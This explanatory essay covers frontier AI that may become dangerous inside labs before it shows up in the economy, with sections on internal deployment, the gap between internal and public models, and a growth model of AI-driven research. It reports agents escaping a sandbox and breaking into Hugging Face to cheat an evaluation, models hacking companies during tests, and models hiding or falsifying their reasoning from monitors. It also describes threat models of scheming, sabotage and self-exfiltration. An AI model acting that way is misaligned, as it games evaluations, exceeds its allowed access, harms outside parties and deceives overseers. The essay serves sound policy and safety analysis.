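# Dangerous AI inside a lab before it has any measurable effect on the economy

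## What it means for AI to be dangerous before it affects the economy

Companies that train advanced AI models usually use a new model internally for weeks or months before they sell it. During that time, the model may be the most capable AI system in existence, and only the company's staff can use it. Several researchers have argued that a system could become dangerous at this stage, before it has any effect measurable in economic statistics.

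Suppose a company finishes training a model in March that is better at programming and designing experiments than any model on sale. The company gives it to a few hundred of its own researchers but doesn't sell it. By April the model is writing most of the code for the next training run and testing ideas overnight that would have taken a person a week. Its successor is ready in June instead of the autumn, and the company uses it the same way. The March model would appear in the national accounts only as spending on salaries, electricity and chips.

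Parts of this scenario have already happened. Anthropic used an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and exploit them without human help. Anthropic cited that ability as its reason for not releasing the model generally, and gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

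### The basic terms

A frontier developer, or lab for short, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Delaney and colleagues also count internal versions of a released model that have extra capabilities, broader access or weaker safety filters. This wider definition is useful because a lab can have a more dangerous version of a model it sells to the public, such as a "helpful-only" version that complies with requests the public version would refuse.

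An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment differs from incompetence, since a misaligned system may be very good at its work. If it also hides what it is doing, researchers call this scheming. A lab could give important work to a system without knowing that it is scheming.

AI forecasters define milestones in two ways. Impact-defined milestones are marked by AI's effect on the economy or society, and capability-defined milestones by what a system can do, whether or not anyone outside the lab uses it. Both kinds are common. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and puts those based on societal change and those based on critical capabilities in separate categories. The best-known impact-defined term is "transformative AI", which originally meant AI that brings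 about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same, lends itself to a capability definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, ties the term to systems able to automate all or nearly all of AI research and development.

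Sarma and colleagues also split the arrival of a new ability into three stages. It first exists in one system, "likely within the company that developed it", then becomes part of widely used products, and later begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs or national security. An AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey that the RAND report cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap shows how far apart the same experts can place the two kinds of milestone, but it is a poor forecast of how long adoption will take, because small changes in wording shift such answers a great deal.

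The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe. In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that this is the date to worry about, rather than the day AI systems visibly take charge. *The date of AI Takeover* gives three examples. In one, a superhuman system is still contained and has harmed no one. Kokotajlo considers it already too late, because nobody knows how to align the system, other developers will soon build their own, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. In another, the economic effect comes first, as weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. The point of no return could therefore come before or after the economic effect.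 Kokotajlo also allows that people might lose influence over the future gradually, over years, rather than on one day.

### Research automation and decisive abilities

The scenario comes in two forms, which call for different evidence.

One way an AI system can be dangerous before it affects the economy is by automating AI research, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI more capable. The system need not be good at hacking, persuasion or strategy, and may pose no threat on its own. The danger is that its work produces successors before governments, or the lab's own safety staff, are prepared for them.

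The other form is a system whose abilities, in hacking or strategy for example, are already strong enough for it or its controller to overcome organised human resistance without further research. A lab could in principle build such a system by ordinary training, with human researchers doing all the work.

Research automation can lead to decisive abilities in a few steps. A lab uses a model to improve its training methods, and this produces a second model that is better at research. The lab then gives the second model the same job, and it produces a third sooner than the first could have. Apollo Research's summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop. Many of the skills that make a good researcher, such as planning a long project, writing software and spotting the flaw in an argument, are also useful for other things, including hacking. A later model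 may therefore have decisive abilities that nobody aimed for or has yet tested for.

*A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (Apollo Research, 2026) traces how an AI system that does AI research might pass its misalignment on to its successors until people lose control. The map starts from three conditions: the lab uses the system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and it is misaligned and inclined to scheme. Labs openly say they use AI for AI research. The third condition is an assumption, which the map does not establish for any existing model. Even if the system is perfectly obedient, repeated rounds of AI research can still produce a successor with decisive abilities, and the danger then depends on who gives it orders.

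The loop in which AI models help build better models can also stall. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and a faster programmer does not make a training run finish sooner. How much the loop speeds up AI development is an empirical question, and its existence alone does not settle it.

### The claim

The claim is that an AI system can have a dangerous capability before the system itself has a measurable effect outside the lab, and that the point of no return might even pass before then.

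The word "itself" limits the claim to the economic effects of the dangerous model, because AI as a whole already affects the economy in 2026. Companies are building enough data centres to show up in investment figures, and businesses and consumers pay for the models that labs have released. An unreleased model contributes to some of this, since it runs on purchased chips. But spending on chips looks the same in the accounts whether the model running on them is harmless or dangerous, and sales figures cover only the models on sale. The size of AI's overall effect on GDP therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim.

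The word "perhaps" also matters, because a dangerous capability is a much weaker condition than a point of no return. Mythos Preview is good evidence that a lab can have a system with a dangerous capability for weeks before announcing it, but it is no evidence that this capability was decisive or that anything irreversible was close.

The claim holds even without secrecy. If a lab published a full description of its internal model on the day training ended, the model's effect on output and employment would still be too small to measure. However, weaker models might change the economy a great deal before any lab trains a dangerous one, and people would then have more warning.

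### Where the idea comes from

Kokotajlo made the economic version of the argument in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He objected to defining transformative AI by economic growth and to judging the speed of AI progress by how quickly world output doubles, arguing that the point of no return might come years before growth picks up. In his "sonic boom" scenario, a series of better research tools arrives before the first ones good enough to speed up the economy have done so, and at least one of the later tools can bring about a point of no return very quickly. This is close to research automation as described above. Another of his scenarios, a political or military takeover by AI, corresponds to decisive abilities. Kokotajlo was not writing specifically about labs, and he cautioned that his arguments are not conclusive and that the point of no return might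 equally come with the growth or years after it.

In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It criticised labs and outside evaluators, including METR itself, for concentrating on tests shortly before release. Such tests suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger customers and do little harm before they are sold. METR argued that a powerful model in a lab already exposes the public to three risks before those tests take place. Thieves can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or the algorithmic secrets behind it. Employees can misuse the model, leaving a handful of people to decide in secret what to do with it. And AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, may pursue goals that nobody gave them. They might sabotage further research,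 copy their own weights off the company's computers or recruit human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could begin during training.

METR mentions only in a footnote that stopping all use of a model doesn't prevent its theft. A lab worried about its customers can withdraw the model from sale, and one worried about its staff or its agents can halt internal use, but the weights still exist and can be stolen if security is weak.

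METR therefore compared AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before deployment. It asked labs to forecast dangerous abilities before training, test for them before widespread internal use, monitor internal use better, and be more open about unreleased models. It still considered tests before release necessary. METR was arguing about where risk arises and did not measure how dangerous any particular model was. It did not discuss economic growth either, but its argument extends easily to economic effects, because a model with no customers has no sales to count.

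In April 2025, Apollo Research published a report by Stix and colleagues that defined internal deployment and made it a subject for policy. The two dangers it covers are loss of control over a scheming system and a build-up of power that outsiders fail to notice. Legislators soon took up the subject. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models, and Delaney and colleagues find nearly identical text in New York's RAISE Act. European law is less clear about internal use.

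### Possible, likely, already happening

People who discuss this scenario often slide between three assertions: that it could happen, that it probably will, and that it has begun.

Showing that AI could become dangerous inside a lab before it measurably affects the economy requires a sequence of events in which every step is plausible. Kokotajlo and METR provide such a sequence. Mythos Preview is a real example of one step, in which a dangerous ability was in internal use before any announcement.

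To judge how likely this scenario is, we need to estimate how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next, how long labs will keep their best systems to themselves, how often training produces a misaligned system, and how quickly the economy absorbs weaker models in the meantime. A person can accept every step of the scenario as plausible and still think the whole improbable, because several things have to go wrong together. Companies' plans are weak evidence of how likely it is. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which is evidence of what the company is trying to do and roughly when it hopes to succeed.

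Only evidence from inside the labs can show that this scenario has begun, and some became available in 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's pace of improvement had roughly doubled, probably mainly because of AI assistance. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This evidence suggests that research automation is under way to some degree, but that the catastrophic danger it might lead to had not arrived by July. Both assessments cover a single company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative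 about the pace of research, so outsiders cannot check it.

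## Why the strongest models are used inside the lab first

After training a new model, a lab has to test it, build safeguards and set up the service that customers will use before it can sell the model. Its own staff can start using it much sooner. Even a lab that wanted to release everything as fast as possible would therefore have some internal-external gap, meaning a difference between the best model it uses internally and the best model the public can use.

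### From training to release

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The model has no tools yet and cannot act on anything. Along the way, the lab saves copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints, and tests them to see how training is going.

The model first acts during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Many of these tasks involve writing and running code, which the model does in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep it away from the lab's real systems and the internet. Sandboxes sometimes fail. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

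Once a snapshot looks useful, the lab gives it to staff, perhaps to a small team first and later to most employees. The model is then allowed to work with the lab's computers and data, and engineers who give it tasks let it read and change the company's code and run programs. This is now routine. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. AI Frontiers noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that internal systems increasingly had access to training infrastructure as well as code. A model with that access could do damage that a public chatbot could not. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, expect that future internal models might run unauthorised copies of themselves on company servers or tamper with the training of their successors.

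Labs do not necessarily test a model for safety before they start using it internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes labs doing this testing during internal deployment, over weeks or months. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

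Some of the tests are themselves risky. Testers may switch off the safeguards that would make a model refuse to hack, because they need to measure its full ability. Gioino describes two cases that came to light in July 2026. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing, while running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Classifiers are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers.

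Before releasing a model to customers, the lab trains it to refuse certain requests, puts classifiers around it and sets up monitoring for misuse. Staff may keep using a version without some of these safeguards. Chan suspects that the evaluations labs publish before a release have therefore not always reflected how the labs themselves used the model.

Labs can also release a model in stages, giving selected partners access before the public. By the time the public gets access, the model has been able to act on the lab's own systems for most of the time it has been in operation. It has had permission to do so since staff began using it, and was occasionally able to do so without permission before that.

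### How large the gap is

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and then gave access only to a small group of partners. An early version was already in internal use on 24 February. The public got its first model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, 15 weeks later, on 9 June, according to the newsletter article *Grounded*. Three days after its release, the US Commerce Department had Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 worldwide, citing an unspecified national security concern.

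AI Frontiers reported in August 2025 that every model behind the major chatbots had spent months as an internal model before its release. At the time, OpenAI was holding back a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and did not plan to release it for months.

In *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), Brinton tried to measure how much more capable Anthropic's internal models were than its public ones, which a delay in weeks doesn't show. He used a chart from METR's assessment of the company that plots public models and internal snapshots on AECI, Anthropic's version of a capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR dated each internal snapshot by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. The comparison runs from late February, when the early version of Mythos Preview appears on the chart,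 to late September, when a snapshot METR calls Model 4 appears. For each day in that period, Brinton compared the capability available inside the company with the capability available to the public, and the average difference was about 5 points.

Averaging by day gives more weight to gaps that last longer. Suppose an internal model is 6 points ahead of the public one for 60 days, and then a release cuts the lead to 3 points for 30 days. The average over the 90 days is (6 × 60 + 3 × 30) / 90, or 5 points.

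*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses a trend of 29 points a year for the same chart. At that rate, 5 points is about nine weeks of progress.

The gap varies a lot around the average. dprkay notes that two of the internal snapshots, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress. Brinton's own estimates range from 4.5 to 5.4 points, depending on his assumptions. The highest accounts for the period when Fable 5 was unavailable, since withdrawing a public model widens the gap even if nothing changes inside the lab. He also starts counting on the day a much stronger internal model arrived, when the gap was probably unusually wide. Starting a few months earlier might have given a lower average.

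Another problem is that the chart covers only Anthropic's models. The public can also use models from OpenAI, Google and others. If one of these was better than Anthropic's best public model on a given day, Brinton's figure overstates how far behind the public was.

The scale is also Anthropic's own version of an index created by the research organisation Epoch AI. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch combines 37 benchmarks, and he thinks Anthropic probably uses a larger set that includes internal tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for those tests, which would inflate their scores. Because Brinton subtracts one Claude model's score from another's, this would exaggerate the gap only if it inflated newer models' scores more than older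 ones'.

Other weaknesses could make the figure too low. A small team may have had a snapshot some time before most employees did. Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report and used that right heavily, so the chart may not include every strong model the company had.

I would treat Brinton's 5 points as a rough estimate for one company over seven months. I would be surprised if the true lead were zero or a full year, but the evidence doesn't narrow it much further than between weeks and a few months.

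Even a gap of that size can mislead people about how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. He finds that this explanation fails once the internal models are added to the chart.

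### Why a constant delay hides more as progress speeds up

If progress is steady, the gap in capability is the rate of progress multiplied by the delay. A lab that improves its models by 14 index points a year and releases each one after a four-month delay has a gap of 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points. If progress doubles to 28 points a year and the delay stays at four months, the gap grows to about 9.3 points. To keep the gap at 4.7 points, the lab would have to cut the delay to two months.

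These numbers are illustrative, though a doubling is in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic. In practice, a lab's best internal model improves in jumps, so the gap is widest just after staff get a new model and shrinks when the public gets one.

The same gap in points can also matter more at some levels than at others. Two models that differ by 5 points may both be harmless, or the stronger one may be the first that can break into well-defended computers. An index that averages many benchmarks would not distinguish these two cases.

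### What widens the gap and what narrows it

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the delay before labs release their best models to grow. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) argues that the drawbacks of releasing a lab's best model will increase while the benefits shrink.

One drawback of releasing a model is the work involved. A release requires classifiers, a user interface, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal review and publicity. It also requires extra training in skills that customers want and AI researchers don't need, such as designing slides or making animated videos. All of this takes effort away from building the next model. That may not matter much when progress is slow, but a lab that believes it is in a close race will be reluctant to accept even a short delay.

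Labs might also use their models privately to avoid a political backlash. Patel thinks AI is probably a year or two away from automating some office jobs from start to finish, though labour market data do not yet show this. Each new release could then threaten the jobs of another group of workers. The backlash is a prediction, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that a government can already react to a release within days. The stated reason in that case was national security, not jobs.

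Labs also have good reasons to worry about misuse, so a wider gap between their internal and public models is not always a sign that they are hiding something. Users can often find wording that gets around a model's safeguards (jailbreaking), and a model that helps a security team find flaws in its software could help a criminal do the same. Delaying release gives defenders time to prepare, which AI Frontiers calls an "adaptation buffer." It suggests that cybersecurity firms use this time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to security partners first fits this idea.

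The strongest incentive in Patel's account is to get ahead. He thinks a lab would earn far more in the long run by being first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than by selling more of its current products. A model that speeds up research is worth more to a lab if rivals don't have it, and AI Frontiers asks why a company would give its competitors such a tool. Labs guard against helping each other in this way. Anthropic told METR that it aimed its redactions at information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

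Patel supports his case with figures from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness, in a passage that AdamYedidia (2026) quotes in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. The firm estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, not figures from Anthropic's accounts. If they are roughly right, serving customers takes up less than a third of the company's computing power, and Anthropic is already Claude's largest user or close to it. The figures do not show that Anthropic is delaying releases because of its own use, since a lab can use a model heavily and also sell it.

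Several forces push the other way:

- **Revenue.** Chips and salaries cost money, and a lab that keeps its best model to itself has to pay for them with sales of weaker ones or with investors' money.
- **Rivals.** If a competitor sells a model as good as the one a lab is holding back, the lab loses customers and gains little from secrecy. This works only while several labs are close together. A lab with a long lead could withhold its best model and still sell the best product on the market.
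- **Users' feedback.** Millions of users try things that a few thousand employees never would, and their complaints show the lab where a model fails. Patel counts the chance to improve alignment this way among the main benefits of public release.

Public release has other benefits, most of which go to people other than the lab and its customers. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on release policy, argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand AI and react to it in time, and that wide access keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. Public release also gives outside safety researchers better systems to study. A lab that weighed only its own interests would give these benefits little weight and release its models later than would be best for everyone else. The essay adds that a lab could provide some of the benefits by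 giving access to selected researchers, policymakers and businesses.

Patel's argument that faster progress widens the gap at a given delay is simple arithmetic. His claim that the delay will lengthen is more speculative. AI Frontiers was already describing delays of months in 2025, and the 15 weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 is not clearly longer. But the incentives he describes would be strongest when AI does much more of the research than it does now, so past delays may be a poor guide to future ones.

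### Staff who doubt that their newest models can be released

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that by November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. According to them, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

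The sources were concerned because reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for whoever is monitoring them.

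Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. People at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. In one version, outsiders would still get some access through products for business, science and mathematics, so a lab could keep earning money from its best models without letting the public use them directly.

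An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work.

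Releasing models more slowly widens the gap between what a lab's staff and the public can use, unless the lab also slows its internal use. Delaying pretraining holds up the next model for both groups, so it need not widen the gap.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small or a large share of the two companies' staff. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a journalist. It is easier to confirm that much stronger unreleased models exist, because the labs have shown some of what these models can do. Mills gives the example of an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

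If the doubts are justified, keeping the models inside the lab solves only part of the problem. It reduces misuse by outsiders, since a lab knows its employees and can limit what each of them does. It does much less about misalignment, because the model still works on the lab's code and may help train its successor. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous for AI research, so he wants labs to release a model before using it to build the next one. He thinks the problems a lab must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. If monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he sees no reason to trust them to catch it sabotaging training data.

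That argument seems too strong as a general rule. A model might be well aligned and still unsafe to publish, because a determined stranger could trick it into giving dangerous help that no employee would ask for. But the argument applies directly to the models that worried Mills's sources, who feared developers could not control those models even in internal tests.

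## How AI that does AI research can speed up its own development

A lab that keeps its best model to itself can use it to build a better one, then use that model to build the next. Whether progress keeps accelerating or gets only a one-time boost depends largely on a ratio called r, which weighs the gains from extra research effort against how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and researchers disagree about what else would hold the process back.

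### The loop step by step

AI starts to speed up its own development when a lab gives it research work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) divides this work roughly in two. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs and assemble datasets, while research scientists choose questions, design experiments and decide how to use the lab's computing power. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. At that time, AI helped mostly with engineering. A machine learning researcher at the workshop said that models could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. A lab employee described using internal AI tools to make about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a lab trains its next models.

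This work improves the lab's software, in a broad sense that includes training algorithms, improvements made after training, better use of computing power while a model is answering, and synthetic data. This list comes from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Much of the improvement may come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. They tested only pretraining, with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train a frontier model.

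Better software then gives the lab a better model from the same computers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Some of the gain comes after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a larger example from OpenAI, whose GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149. These gains still required computing power for reinforcement learning.

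In the last step, the lab gives its researchers the new model, which takes over more of the work than its predecessor could.

A lab can use AI to improve its own AI without having any customers. It has to pay for chips, but sales are only one way to fund them. To find out whether a new algorithm works, the lab trains a model with it and measures the result. OpenAI, for instance, measures pretraining loss on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that, by this measure, OpenAI's models have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

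AI could also speed up its own development by designing better chips or helping to make more of them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats these as separate loops. Both involve chip designers, equipment makers and factories, so many people outside the lab would notice them. Only the software loop can run inside one company on computers it already has.

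### A growth model of the loop

Economists describe research with an equation that also works for AI software:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, roughly how much useful work the same chips can do with it. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of the software halves the percentage rate at which the same team improves it.

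While people do the research, L grows only as fast as the lab can hire. Once AI does all of it, L grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of L gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

If the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

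Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of the software takes 6 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1.2, that factor is 0.87, and the first four doublings take 6.0, 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. With λ = 0.7, the factor is 1.23, and they take 6.0, 7.4, 9.1 and 11.2 months.

| λ, with β = 1 | r | Length of fifth doubling | Time for five doublings (32-fold) | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
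|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 months | 23 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 13.8 months | 47 months | 182 months |

With λ = 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would take 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. Taken literally, the equation implies that software would become infinitely good in under four years, which is impossible. The fortieth doubling would take about 20 hours, which is too short to train and test a frontier model. Software efficiency also has a limit, because any task takes some minimum amount of computation. Well before that limit, the easy improvements would run out, β would rise, and r would fall below 1. The equation is therefore useful only for the first several doublings.

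Progress can also accelerate at different rates for the same r. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the doublings take about 90 months in total instead of 46.

AI research could still be dangerous with an r below 1. When AI takes over the research, the lab's effective workforce may quickly grow many times over, and progress would jump even if it slowed down afterwards. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a model that can do AI research from one with decisive abilities. If it takes three, a lab with r = 0.7 would get there months later than a lab with r = 1.2.

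### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r from past growth. If software and research labour have both grown at steady rates, then L^λ × A^(−β) in the equation must have stayed constant. This means λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour.

With Epoch AI's sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, r would be above 1 if the research input grew less than sixfold a year, and below 1 if it grew more. The input is hard to measure because counting staff ignores differences in skill, and it is unclear how to count the chips researchers use for experiments.

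In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and keep accelerating without additional chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and extend below 1. The article also describes the available measures of research inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

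Some forecasts also depend on people's guesses. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a Forethought paper, objected that half the inputs to one of its calculations were guesses from five lab employees. The reader accepted that crude estimates can be useful, but worried that presenting them formally would make them look more reliable than they are.

Estimates of r based on past data are too high because many algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network at a time, might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. If a lab discovers the design and then buys far more chips, the measured gain from the algorithm includes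 a benefit that came from the chips. A software explosion would happen with a nearly fixed stock of chips, so it would not get that benefit.

Davidson thinks the error is small. In another of his examples, a lab trains a model in 2026 with three times the computing power it used in 2025. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 3.3 times as much computing power to match that model. If the lab tests its 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, it measures a gain of only 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months, so their computing power grows little in between and the error stays small.

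Even a modest correction matters when r is close to 1, though. Correcting a yearly gain from 3.3 times to 2.5 times reduces it from 1.7 doublings to 1.3, which would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. The correction would be smaller if labs measured more often, but how often they measure is not public. Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

### Computing power for experiments

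The equation above counts only research labour, but researchers also need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses "4x serial labor acceleration" to mean that AI helps a lab as much as having all its employees work four times as fast. If the lab had no more chips than before, this would make software progress only 2.1 times as fast, because the speedup is the labour multiplier raised to the power of 0.55. A hundred times as much labour would make it about 13 times as fast. Tadepalli uses this formula to argue that more computing power explains part of the acceleration that METR attributed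 to AI at Anthropic.

Under this formula, extra labour always helps. Economists also use formulas in which labour and chips are harder to substitute for each other, so a lab's chips can cap progress no matter how many AI researchers it runs. It is hard to tell from history which kind of formula is right, because labs have hired people and bought chips at the same time.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link progress in algorithms to spending on computing power. Their model fits the steady growth from 2019 to 2025 in computing power and in the length of tasks that AI can complete. They acknowledge that the model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. A model in which researchers' labour drives progress could fit the same steady growth, so the fit is weak evidence against an explosion.

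Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives more direct evidence that chips matter. A team at the University of Chicago reviewed the literature and ran some small tests. It found that the largest advances in algorithms had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. If the next large advances are similar, thousands of AIs running small experiments might miss them.

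Eth and Davidson accept that experiments take a lot of computing power but see ways around this limit. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power experiments need in the past, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips might be able to run more and more of them. In Greenblatt's formula, the effective computing power for research would then grow with AI labour, and the bottleneck would largely disappear.

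Better software reduces the compute an experiment needs when a lab can learn enough by training a model of a given capability, but not when the lab has to test an idea with as many operations as a frontier training run uses. The Chicago team's findings suggest that the need for tests at that scale has been a real constraint for the most important ideas, although the findings come from research done by people rather than AI.

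Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that progress in algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

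The two statements are compatible. The operations counted for a training run exclude the experiments that led up to it, and a lab may use a lot of computation on experiments to find an algorithm that lets the final run use little. Small training runs are therefore good evidence that algorithms matter, but not that a lab could keep finding better ones without many chips. The figure also covers only most of the year's Claude models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the strongest may have used more operations.

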